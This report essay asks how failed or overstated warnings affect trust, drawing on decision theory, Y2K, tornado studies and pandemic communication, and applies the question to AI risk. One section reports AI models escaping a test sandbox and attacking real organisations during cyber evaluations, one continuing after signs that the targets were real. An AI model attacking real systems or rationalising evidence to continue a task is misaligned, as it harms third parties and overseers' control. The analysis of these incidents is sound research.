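Most of these studies concern novices, who may not be the most worrying group. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone amateurs still lack practical skill, while groups with skills and equipment can turn better information into real capability. The review also warns against comparing written tests directly with laboratory trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) listed biological misuse among the activities the company had disrupted since December 2025. According to CBS News'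 *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the people Anthropic blocked included scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". That wording does not establish that anyone was building a weapon.

The early warning was premature about knowledge, since AI gave little measurable help in the 2024 tests but a great deal in Zhang and colleagues' study of 2025 models. None of these trials tested whether the models of late 2026 would help a novice do the practical work.

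### Models that broke into real companies

Kevin Beaumont was right to dismiss the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. But in the summer of 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests.

OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, reporting on 21 July that several models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported break-ins at three organisations. In August, Gold's CNN article *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case. In September, Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported similar incidents involving Google's Gemini and three companies.

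Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against real people and organisations during its tests. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, quotes the institute as explaining that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, a setup that differs from the one the public gets.

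Gold described the models as "going rogue", which suggests that they had aims of their own. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models to break into a fictional target and said that the models had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and another stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task.

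But the models were partly to blame, as well as the faulty set-up. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that reading in September, after its researchers reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

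By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident and searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. The four incidents involved seven test runs. That total can't be used to estimate how often the models would attack someone if they had the opportunity, because in most of the recorded activity they had none. Many of the records had nothing to do with hacking, and only 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access.

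The general warning that AI would learn to break into real systems was premature when people first dismissed it, but it has now come true. The incidents are not a measure of how often criminals succeed with AI today, because the testers had switched off safeguards that criminals would normally face.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The 80% figure would therefore already be misleading as a description of Anthropic's current models. The company is cautious about the improvement because the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

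## How much should a failed warning lower trust in the next one?

How much trust a source should lose after a failed warning depends mostly on how confident it sounded. Someone who gave an event a 5% chance should lose almost no credibility when it doesn't happen, while someone who called it nearly certain should lose a great deal. Ignoring a source after one failure can be a mistake, because a warning that fails at first may later come true, as the warning about AI models breaking into real computer systems did.

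### The boy who lied and the boy who was unsure

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy falsely shouts "Wolf!" so many times that nobody believes him when one comes. The traditional moral is about liars, but people now accuse anyone whose alarm came to nothing of "crying wolf", even someone who honestly thought there was a small chance of disaster. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and the villagers find none and call him an alarmist. By the third day nobody comes when he shouts, and the wolf eats them all, although he never said anything false.

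Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, argued in 2026 that honest warners should expect most of their alarms to be false. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a wasted trip up the hill, a 1% chance of a wolf is enough to justify a warning, even though about 99 in 100 such warnings would lead to wasted trips. Several people had asked Grace whether AI safety advocates had cried wolf about some earlier GPT model, as if a single false alarm would be shameful. She thinks this attitude makes people afraid to mention real risks, because they expect only one chance to raise an alarm.

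### When a warning is worth acting on

Weather forecasters have long used a general version of Grace's rule, called the cost-loss threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, derive it from the fable. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would prevent, and *p* the probability of that loss if nobody acts:

| | No wolf | Wolf | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
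| Villagers respond | *C* | *C* | *C* |
| Villagers stay at home | 0 | *L* | *pL* |

Responding is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, or in other words when *p* > *C*/*L*.

Roulston and Smith also assign dollar values to the fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour lose $60 in total, and three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The threshold is therefore 10%. If the boy warns the village at that threshold, up to 90% of his alarms could be false and he would still be doing his job, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false ones.

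The formula assumes that the precaution always works and that only the average outcome matters. A village that would starve without its flock has reason to act at a lower probability. The type of precaution matters too. One reader of the parable distinguished a boy who says every day that a wolf might come that evening from a boy who raises the alarm whenever he has a 5% suspicion. A 5% chance every evening adds up to a 64% chance of at least one wolf over twenty evenings, which might justify building a fence once but not running up the hill twenty times.

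One reply to Grace is that people may ignore a warning they believe because acting on it would cost them too much. Suppose responding to an alarm costs the shepherd a hundredth of what he could lose, but costs his neighbours, who own fewer sheep, a tenth of what they could lose. If the chance of a wolf is 5%, the shepherd should respond and the neighbours should not. They may stay at home even if they trust him completely, because each trip costs them $10 and saves them $5 on average. People who ignore a warning about AI may likewise believe it. A company that delays a product pays for the delay, while other people may bear most of the harm that the delay would prevent.

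Roulston and Smith recommend stating the probability, so that each listener can compare it with their own threshold. Someone who can only warn or stay silent must choose one threshold for everybody, and allow for people who stop listening after too many false alarms. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the warner's threshold *t*, so if they warn only when the probability is at least 60%, 60% of people respond. If every probability is equally common and responding is very little burden, the harm prevented is proportional to *t*(1 − *t*²). That is greatest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

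This result supports another reply to Grace, that warners have good reason to protect their credibility for as long as people overreact to false alarms. But raising the threshold for warning has almost no benefit for rare disasters, because forecasters are seldom confident that one is coming, and someone who waits to be nearly certain will usually give no warning at all. Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5% when the event was rare and the audience was intolerant of false alarms.

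### What a false alarm reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a false alarm should lower trust in its source. Suppose listeners think a source is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, and that 5% of an informed source's warnings come true, compared with 1% of an uninformed source's. The chance that a given warning is a false alarm is then 95% if the source is informed and 99% if it is not. After one false alarm, the probability that the source is informed falls from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%.

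Twenty false alarms in a row are stronger evidence. An informed source would have a 36% chance of such a run (0.95²⁰) and an uninformed one an 82% chance, so belief that the source is informed falls to about 30%.

If an informed source's warnings implied a 90% chance of harm, only 10% of them would be false alarms, so a single failure would cut the probability that the source is informed to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%.

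| Chance implied by an informed source | False alarms in a row | Belief that the source is informed | Chance that the next warning comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 1 | 49% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 20 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 0 | 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 2 | 1% | 1.9% |

Two failed warnings at 90% probability lower trust far more than twenty at 5%, because an informed source's 90% warnings should rarely fail but its 5% warnings usually will. The cautious source can also recover quickly. An event is five times as likely to follow an informed source's warning as an uninformed one's, so one correct warning after twenty false alarms would raise belief that the source is informed from 30% to 69%.

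Losing trust in a source is not always enough reason to ignore it, as the last column of the table shows. Grace's shepherd has a threshold of 1%. After twenty false alarms at 5%, the next warning still has a 2.2% chance of coming true, so he should act on it. He should even act after two failures at 90%, but that result depends on the assumption that 1% of uninformed warnings come true. If almost none did, the chance would be about 0.9% and he could ignore the warning.

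The calculation also leaves out a common kind of source, one that has real evidence of a 5% danger but says 90% to get attention. Suppose listeners think a source who says 90% is equally likely to be accurate, exaggerating, or uninformed. After one false alarm, the chance that the source is accurate falls from 33% to 5%, while the chance that it is exaggerating rises to 47% and the chance that it is uninformed rises to 49%. Listeners have learned that the number was too high, but not whether the source knew anything. Exaggerating therefore makes it harder for sources to pass on the evidence they do have.

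People may also hear a stronger warning than the one given. *Should we cry "wolf"?*, a forum discussion about AI, asks whether to raise the alarm over a wolf the size of a chihuahua. Villagers who hear "wolf" will imagine one that could eat them all, and will feel deceived when they see the actual animal. OpenAI's stated concerns about GPT-2 similarly became "too dangerous to release" in later retellings. Stating a probability leaves less room for misunderstanding. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found experimentally that false alarms did less damage when forecasts included a probability.

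### When people act on the warning

These calculations assume that nobody acted on the warning. If people do act, and their precautions prevent 19 out of 20 such harms, an informed warning of a 90% chance of harm would be followed by only a 4.5% chance. When no harm follows, belief that the source is informed falls from 50% to 49%, rather than to 9%. The absence of harm is then very weak evidence against the warning, but it doesn't support the warning either. Better evidence comes from faults that people found and then repaired, and from places that took few precautions.

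The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, left evidence of both kinds. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people predicted power cuts and lost bank records, and a few expected civilisation to collapse. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on the problem, though that total is poorly documented. When the date arrived, most people noticed no problems.

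Thomas (2017) argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that the repairs worked. His best evidence comes from tests in which engineers set clocks forward. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler factory, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence also found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. Some faults escaped the repairs and did serious harm. Software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth, and more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

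In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) looked at those who had prepared least. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small American businesses were not ready, yet none of them suffered serious disruption. The consultancy Gartner had also expected 35% of all Y2K failures to occur during 1999, as companies began financial years that ran into 2000, but nobody reported a critical system failing that year. Quiggin concluded that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted, and that organisations should have fixed most systems only after they failed.

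Thomas answers that suppliers' fixes and better repair tools rescued those who started late. The tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* likewise argues that software patches released worldwide protected countries such as South Korea and Russia. Quiggin asks why Australia, then, could not have waited as Italy did. Perhaps it could have, but not every country could, because somebody had to write the patches.

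Italy is also a weaker comparison than Quiggin suggests, because it did prepare for Y2K, though on a smaller scale than the United States. Figures that Thomas quotes put Italy's Y2K spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States.

Thomas's tests show that dangerous faults existed, but not that they would have caused a general collapse. Quiggin notes that engineers usually design critical equipment to go into a safe state when it fails, and the Swedish reactor did shut down. Faults in industrial equipment also seem to have been uncommon at some companies. The food company Kraft tested 832 controllers and found that 83 used dates, and only about three of those had a fault.

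Computers did contain many date faults, as warned, but the predictions of collapse were overstated. Thomas himself accepts that some people exaggerated the threat to sell equipment and others to get organisations to act. The repairs were probably worth their cost for some systems and not for others. A bus company can easily fix a ticket machine after it prints the wrong date, but an air force can't wait for a missile to fail before fixing it. Quiggin also made an exception for a few critical systems.

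Both men had taken sides before the date arrived. Thomas had led the international Y2K business at the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had written sceptical newspaper columns. Quiggin's *Y2K* observed 25 years later that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that almost no serious peer-reviewed research had assessed the costs and benefits. Thomas objects to people who cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about climate change. He is right that it makes a poor example, because people heeded the warning on a huge scale.

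### Warners with something to gain

Quiggin thought managers had good reason to recommend repairs whether or not the repairs were needed. If nothing went wrong, they could credit the repairs. A manager who recommended waiting risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, for any breakdown. Consultants could also earn fees from the work. People who hear a warning therefore have to judge the source's motives as well as its knowledge.

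*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can demonstrate reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. But an adviser whose interests conflict with the listener's can also tell the truth for a while to build a reputation, then exploit it with a lie.

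A dishonest source has reason to lie when the immediate gain exceeds the value of being believed in future. Suppose a dishonest security consultant expects to earn $100,000 from a client's trust over the next ten years. A false alarm that brings in $5,000 is not worth risking that trust, but one that brings in $500,000 is. A long record of accurate small warnings is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the source suddenly has much more to gain.

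Dishonest advisers are also less certain to be exposed when even honest ones make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information. In this version, dishonest advisers could mislead investors repeatedly without investors becoming sure of their dishonesty, because each false statement might have been an honest error.

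*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) uses a related model to show that suspicion can also silence honest advisers. Suppose half of all consultants are honest and warn only when they see signs of trouble, which are correct 80% of the time. The other half sell repairs and always warn. If a consultant warns and trouble follows, the chance that the consultant is honest falls from 50% to 44%, because an honest one would have warned only 80% of the time and a dishonest one always would. If no trouble follows, it falls to 17%. A warning therefore lowers trust in the consultant even when it is right, whereas silence would prove the consultant honest, because the dishonest ones always warn.

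An honest consultant who wants clients to listen next year may therefore keep quiet about a real danger this year. In Morris's model, if honest advisers care enough about their future influence, listeners learn nothing from anyone's advice. The model assumes listeners know which way a dishonest adviser is biased. That is harder to judge when an AI company warns about its own product, because the warning may reduce sales or advertise how powerful the product is.

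### Warnings that can never fail

A warning without a deadline cannot fail, so its source never has to lose credibility over it. Tergiman and Villeval (2019), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, studied a similar problem in an experiment where experts made announcements to investors. Investors could later detect some lies, but the experts could deny others. Experts with a reputation to protect told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. Listeners who punish only visible failures may likewise encourage people to leave deadlines out of their warnings.

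An undated warning should also earn its source little credit if the harm eventually occurs. Any shepherd can say that a wolf will come one day, so a wolf's arrival ten years later is little evidence that the shepherd was well informed.

Someone with good evidence that a harm is possible can give a rough range for its timing, even if they don't know exactly when to expect it. Suppose they put the chance of a disaster at 50% over the next ten years, spread evenly. After five years without one, half of that 50% has gone, so the chance for the remaining five years should be 25/(25 + 50), or 33%. Anyone who still says 50% for the original deadline needs new evidence. Geoffrey Hinton named a number of years when he predicted AI's effect on radiologists, and he later had to admit that his timing was wrong. He would not have had to if he had said only that AI would outdo them eventually.

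## What do false alarms and overclaiming do to people's trust?

False alarms seem to make people respond less to the next warning, but the effect in experiments is small, and studies of real tornadoes conflict on whether it exists. A source probably loses more trust when a confident claim turns out wrong than when a cautious one does. Most of this evidence comes from familiar dangers such as storms and frost, where people receive many warnings and soon learn how each one turned out.

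### Tornado warnings

America's National Weather Service issues thousands of tornado warnings a year, and about three-quarters are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, depending on the area and period used to calculate the share.

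Tornadoes killed about 52 Americans a year from 1986 to 2007, according to *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* (Black and Ashley, 2011). If the false alarm ratio rose by one standard deviation everywhere, roughly 6 to 15 more people would die each year.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but didn't measure how many people ignored warnings. As Black and Ashley point out, they had no direct evidence that false alarms had made warnings less credible. Geography could explain part of the pattern. In the mid-South, many tornadoes strike at night, and hills and forests hide others. If nobody sees a tornado, the warning counts as a false alarm. Tornadoes at night are also deadlier, partly because people sleep through the warning. The same conditions could therefore raise both the false alarm ratio and the number of deaths without anyone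 losing trust. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for differences such as a tornado's intensity and how early the warning came, but they may not have removed this problem completely.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. By a rough calculation from the published results, the odds of taking any action were 18% lower where that share was ten percentage points higher.

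However, these people had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict people's ratings, and the ratings did not predict what people did. People may learn from false alarms without being able to say how many there were. Or something else about those counties may explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

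Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find the same pattern in a survey of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. On average, about 88% of the warnings in a participant's county had been false, but participants put the figure at 39%. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action.

That study was large enough for its null result to mean something. Its 95% confidence intervals exclude a fall in the odds of more than about 6% for each ten-point rise in the ratio, compared with the 18% in the earlier survey. Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement:

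- Memory. Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning in the past month, while Lim and colleagues asked about past tornadoes in general.
- Range. About 30% of the southeastern participants lived in counties where every warning had been false, and most of the others lived where nearly all had been. People may not notice the difference between 85% and 95%.
- Luck. The average county had only about 13 warnings in five years, so its ratio depended partly on chance. Noise of this kind tends to hide a real effect.

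Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. This doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to take shelter. People who thought warnings were more accurate were also more likely to say they had acted, and the two beliefs were almost unrelated, although they should be near opposites. Some participants may have given high answers to every question. Others may follow the weather closely, and so both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

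The participants' other answers suggest that people are fairly forgiving. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 44% expected to be more critical of it. They reported much more relief after a false alarm than during a warning, and no detectable increase in anger. When asked why they had failed to act in the past, 1,341 people said they had not thought the storm was a threat, while only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. But people's expectations are weak evidence of how they will act in the next emergency.

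In a newer study, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, researchers surveyed 419 residents of Chiba, Japan, about their response to a heavy rain warning in 2023. Those who had thought false alarms were common were not significantly less likely to protect themselves. A survey this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

The disagreement matters less for policy than one might expect. Lim and colleagues advised forecasters to issue a warning when they are unsure. Simmons and Sutter, who did find a cry-wolf effect, calculated that false alarms and shorter warning times had roughly equal effects on casualties. The Weather Service therefore could not save lives by issuing fewer warnings to avoid false alarms or more warnings to catch every tornado.

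### False alarms in the laboratory

An experimenter can assign false alarms at random, which no weather service would do. The best-known experiment of this kind appeared in LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), and LeClerc (2014) describes it in full in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average only when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised most of the students to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a set level, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the student.

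| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | False alarms | Frosts missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice had no influence, because students took the advised action only as often as people without advice would have. Students trusted the computer slightly more when it gave fewer false alarms. But at the 40% threshold they stopped following its advice, perhaps because it had missed most of the frosts.

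An experiment with students tested Roulston and Smith's idea that forecasters could protect their credibility by warning less often. Raising the warning threshold from a 20% to a 30% chance of frost made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Leaving the threshold at 20% and telling students the probability of frost worked better. They then complied more often, and the average expected cost of their choices was $991 a night instead of $1,050. Following the advice every time would have brought it down to $920.

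Between 53% and 68% of warnings were false in every group, so the experiment can't show what would happen if only a tenth of warnings were false, or if 99 in 100 were. It does suggest that people lose patience quickly. In an earlier version, in which nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, students followed the advice for an average of three nights before giving up.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,000 British residents and real money. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all in extreme weather unless they bought protection. After seeing a forecast, they stated the most they would pay for it. One group saw accurate forecasts, while another saw forecasts that stated a 60% to 85%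 chance of extreme weather whenever the true chance was only 15% to 40%. The second group therefore experienced overclaiming as well as false alarms, and about 58% of its warnings were false, compared with 25% in the accurate group.

In the tenth season, everyone got an accurate forecast. When that forecast was a warning, people who had been getting exaggerated forecasts offered an average of 305 points for protection, which was 8% (0.2 standard deviations) less than the 330 offered by people who had been getting accurate ones. When there was no warning, both groups offered 170.

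The fall was smaller than the forecasts' record might justify. Only about 42% of the exaggerated group's warnings had come true, so someone who judged by that record and cared only about average winnings would have offered about 210 points. But nine seasons are not much to learn from, and cautious people will offer extra points for safety.

A third group had forecasts that often understated the danger. They offered more than the accurate group when there was no warning (202 points against 170), which makes sense because they had learned that a calm forecast could be wrong. They also offered more after a warning (349 against 330), although the researchers had predicted that missed alarms would make people distrust the whole system. The stated probability influenced offers more than either kind of error did. Participants still offered more when the forecast gave a higher chance of extreme weather,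 even if previous forecasts had often been wrong.

### Dangers that nobody has lived through

People in both experiments got quick, repeated feedback, which they don't get with a rare danger. A person may hear only one or two warnings of a dam failure or a nuclear attack in a lifetime, so a single false alarm could be their entire experience of the source.

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes repeated false alarms in Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people. In July 2020, workers accidentally set off a siren and a loudspeaker message saying that the dam upstream had failed. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident, who had expected to die the first time, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the director of a centre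 for older people said the alarms had left the centre better prepared.

People in Hawaii also reacted in different ways after a false alert in January 2018 warned them of an incoming ballistic missile. The authorities took 38 minutes to correct it. According to Nautilus, at least one person in a later survey said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more prepared to take precautions next time.

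These cases don't measure how many people stopped responding. They were also malfunctions, and people may judge a faulty siren more harshly than a forecaster who honestly thought there was some danger. Some people don't make that distinction, though. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, about 7% of respondents described a test or a faulty siren, and a few thought forecasters had lied to them.

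Lim told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado alarms in a region used to them may not predict how they would respond to warnings of an unprecedented dam breach. Laboratory work by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz in the 1980s supports the idea that frightening false alarms reduce trust in later warnings. He threatened people with painful electric shocks and then cancelled them, and each cancelled threat made the next one less credible.

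Familiar false alarms may also be easier to forgive. LeClerc cites research on warning systems for drivers, in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause. Someone who hears a tornado warning can usually see a violent storm outside, even if it produces no tornado. But when a new kind of disaster doesn't happen, most people can't tell how close it came.

Stating probabilities may also work less well for rare disasters. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who saw the probability of frost made better decisions overall. But on nights when the probability was between about 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting the roads, they salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. They apparently took a low number as a reason to do nothing. This is a serious drawback for disasters so severe that people should prepare even if the chance is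 only a few per cent.

People who stop responding to warnings may still believe them. The review *Behavioral Fatigue* cites many reports that compliance falls after repeated needless evacuations from wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides. It also notes that evacuating is exhausting, so some people may stay at home because they can't face another journey. Compliance doesn't always fall, though. LeClerc cites an analysis of hurricane evacuations in which most people who had left home unnecessarily would do so again.

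### Confident claims that turn out wrong

Experiments on COVID-19 tested overclaiming more directly, by varying how certain an official or a scientist sounded before people learned that the claim might be wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 328 British adults to read a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, worded with either certainty or uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information.

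People who had read the certain version had a larger drop in their intention to get vaccinated, by 0.34 standard deviations (interval 0.12 to 0.56), and lost more trust in the government. At that effect size, the average person in the "certain" group had a larger drop in intention than about 63% of people in the "uncertain" group. We can't tell from the size of the drop which group ended up more willing to be vaccinated, because a confident announcement might have raised intentions further to begin with.

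Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested different ways of presenting scientists' COVID-19 projections in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, reported in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). Emphasising the uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts, while playing it down increased support in the short term. When the projections were later reversed, that gain could shrink, and trust in science could even fall.

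Overclaiming can therefore benefit the person who does it until somebody exposes it. Exposure took minutes in these experiments, but a warning about a rare or new danger may go uncontradicted for decades. That gives the person who exaggerates longer to benefit and leaves others to deal with the loss of trust. Neither study can show how large that loss would be after a long delay, or whether people would remember who made the claim.

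### What admitting uncertainty costs

Many officials fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming. Some saw a single number, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower.

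People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This may be because readers can see from a range how wrong the figure might be, but are left to imagine the worst when told only that "it could be higher or lower."

Giving a range therefore reduces trust in a source only slightly when good data support it. But the experiments concerned current facts, such as the number of migrants. A forecast of an unprecedented disaster is harder to express as a range, because experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. Readers could reasonably take a range from 0.1% to 10% as a sign that nobody knows, so the loss of trust may not be as small as it was in these experiments.

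Admitting uncertainty also doesn't make a message more persuasive. *A comparative analysis of experienced uncertainties in relation to risk communication* cites pandemic experiments suggesting that admitting uncertainty may not persuade people to get vaccinated. Going by Batteux and colleagues, its main practical benefit is that a source loses less trust when the evidence changes.

### Damage to other sources and to true information

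Bad communication about one subject may make people distrust related ones. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that important information was missing, such as the size of the benefit or the possible harms.

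The survey is weak evidence of how often this happens. It included only people who were already hesitant, and it relied on their own explanations of why they changed their minds. Someone who distrusts vaccines for other reasons may still blame the government's messages.

Experiments provide better evidence that a warning can do harm even when the danger is real. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch tested the effects of alarm about disinformation in the United States for *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024). People who read indiscriminate warnings thought disinformation was more dangerous, were less satisfied with American democracy, and were more supportive of strict limits on online speech. Such warnings may therefore slightly weaken faith in democracy, which is one of the harms blamed on disinformation.

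John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found a similar problem with deepfakes in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). In two survey experiments, they told some participants about deepfakes and then showed them political videos. The information made participants more likely to think a video was fake, even when it was real, and did not make them better at recognising manipulated videos. Politicians could exploit this by dismissing genuine recordings as fake.

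These results apply to a new technology more directly than the tornado studies do, because most participants had little experience of deepfakes. But they are immediate reactions to a message in a survey, so they don't show whether the suspicion lasts, or whether people would be as suspicious of a video from a news outlet they knew. The wording of the warning probably matters too. A warning that "any video could be fake" doesn't help people tell a fake from a real one, so they can only become more suspicious of everything.

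### Do experts judge failed claims differently?

The closest evidence on how scientists and the public judge failed claims concerns failed replications, in which other researchers repeat a study and do not get the same result. In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek asked 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 researchers to judge scientists in this position. Researchers and the public alike generally judged the scientists more by how they had done the work and responded to the replication than by whether the original result was true.

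Scientists seem to expect harsher treatment for being wrong than they would get. Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015) surveyed 281 scientists for *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*. The scientists surveyed overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt a scientist's reputation, and they thought better of someone who admitted the mistake than of someone who didn't. That fits the earlier finding by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues that an apology repairs trust better than a denial after a failure of competence.

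Trust in a whole field may be harder to restore. In *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020), Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich found that people trusted psychology less when they learned that many of its results did not replicate. The researchers then tried to restore trust by describing new transparency rules, explaining why replications fail, or reporting that replication rates had recovered. None of these significantly increased trust, though the studies could have missed small improvements.

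Most of these judgments were about imaginary or unnamed scientists, so friendship, rivalry and politics played no part. A failed replication is also much clearer than a failed warning. It gives other scientists new data on the original question, which the person who made the claim can accept or dispute. When someone warns of a rare disaster and a year passes without one, there is often no result to concede, and experts can keep their earlier view of whether the warning was reasonable or alarmist.

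## Have overstated claims weakened warnings about AI?

Critics of the AI safety movement say its researchers and campaigners have raised so many false alarms that people have stopped listening. Polls show little sign of this. Americans seem at least as worried about extinction from AI as they were in 2023. Most also distrust the people who run AI companies, but the polls can't show whether exaggerated warnings are the reason.

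### The charge

At a conference held by *The New York Times* in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose spoke of "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He said people were starting to discount predictions of disaster because companies kept releasing new systems and no disaster followed.

The charge returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to make AI behave as intended, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

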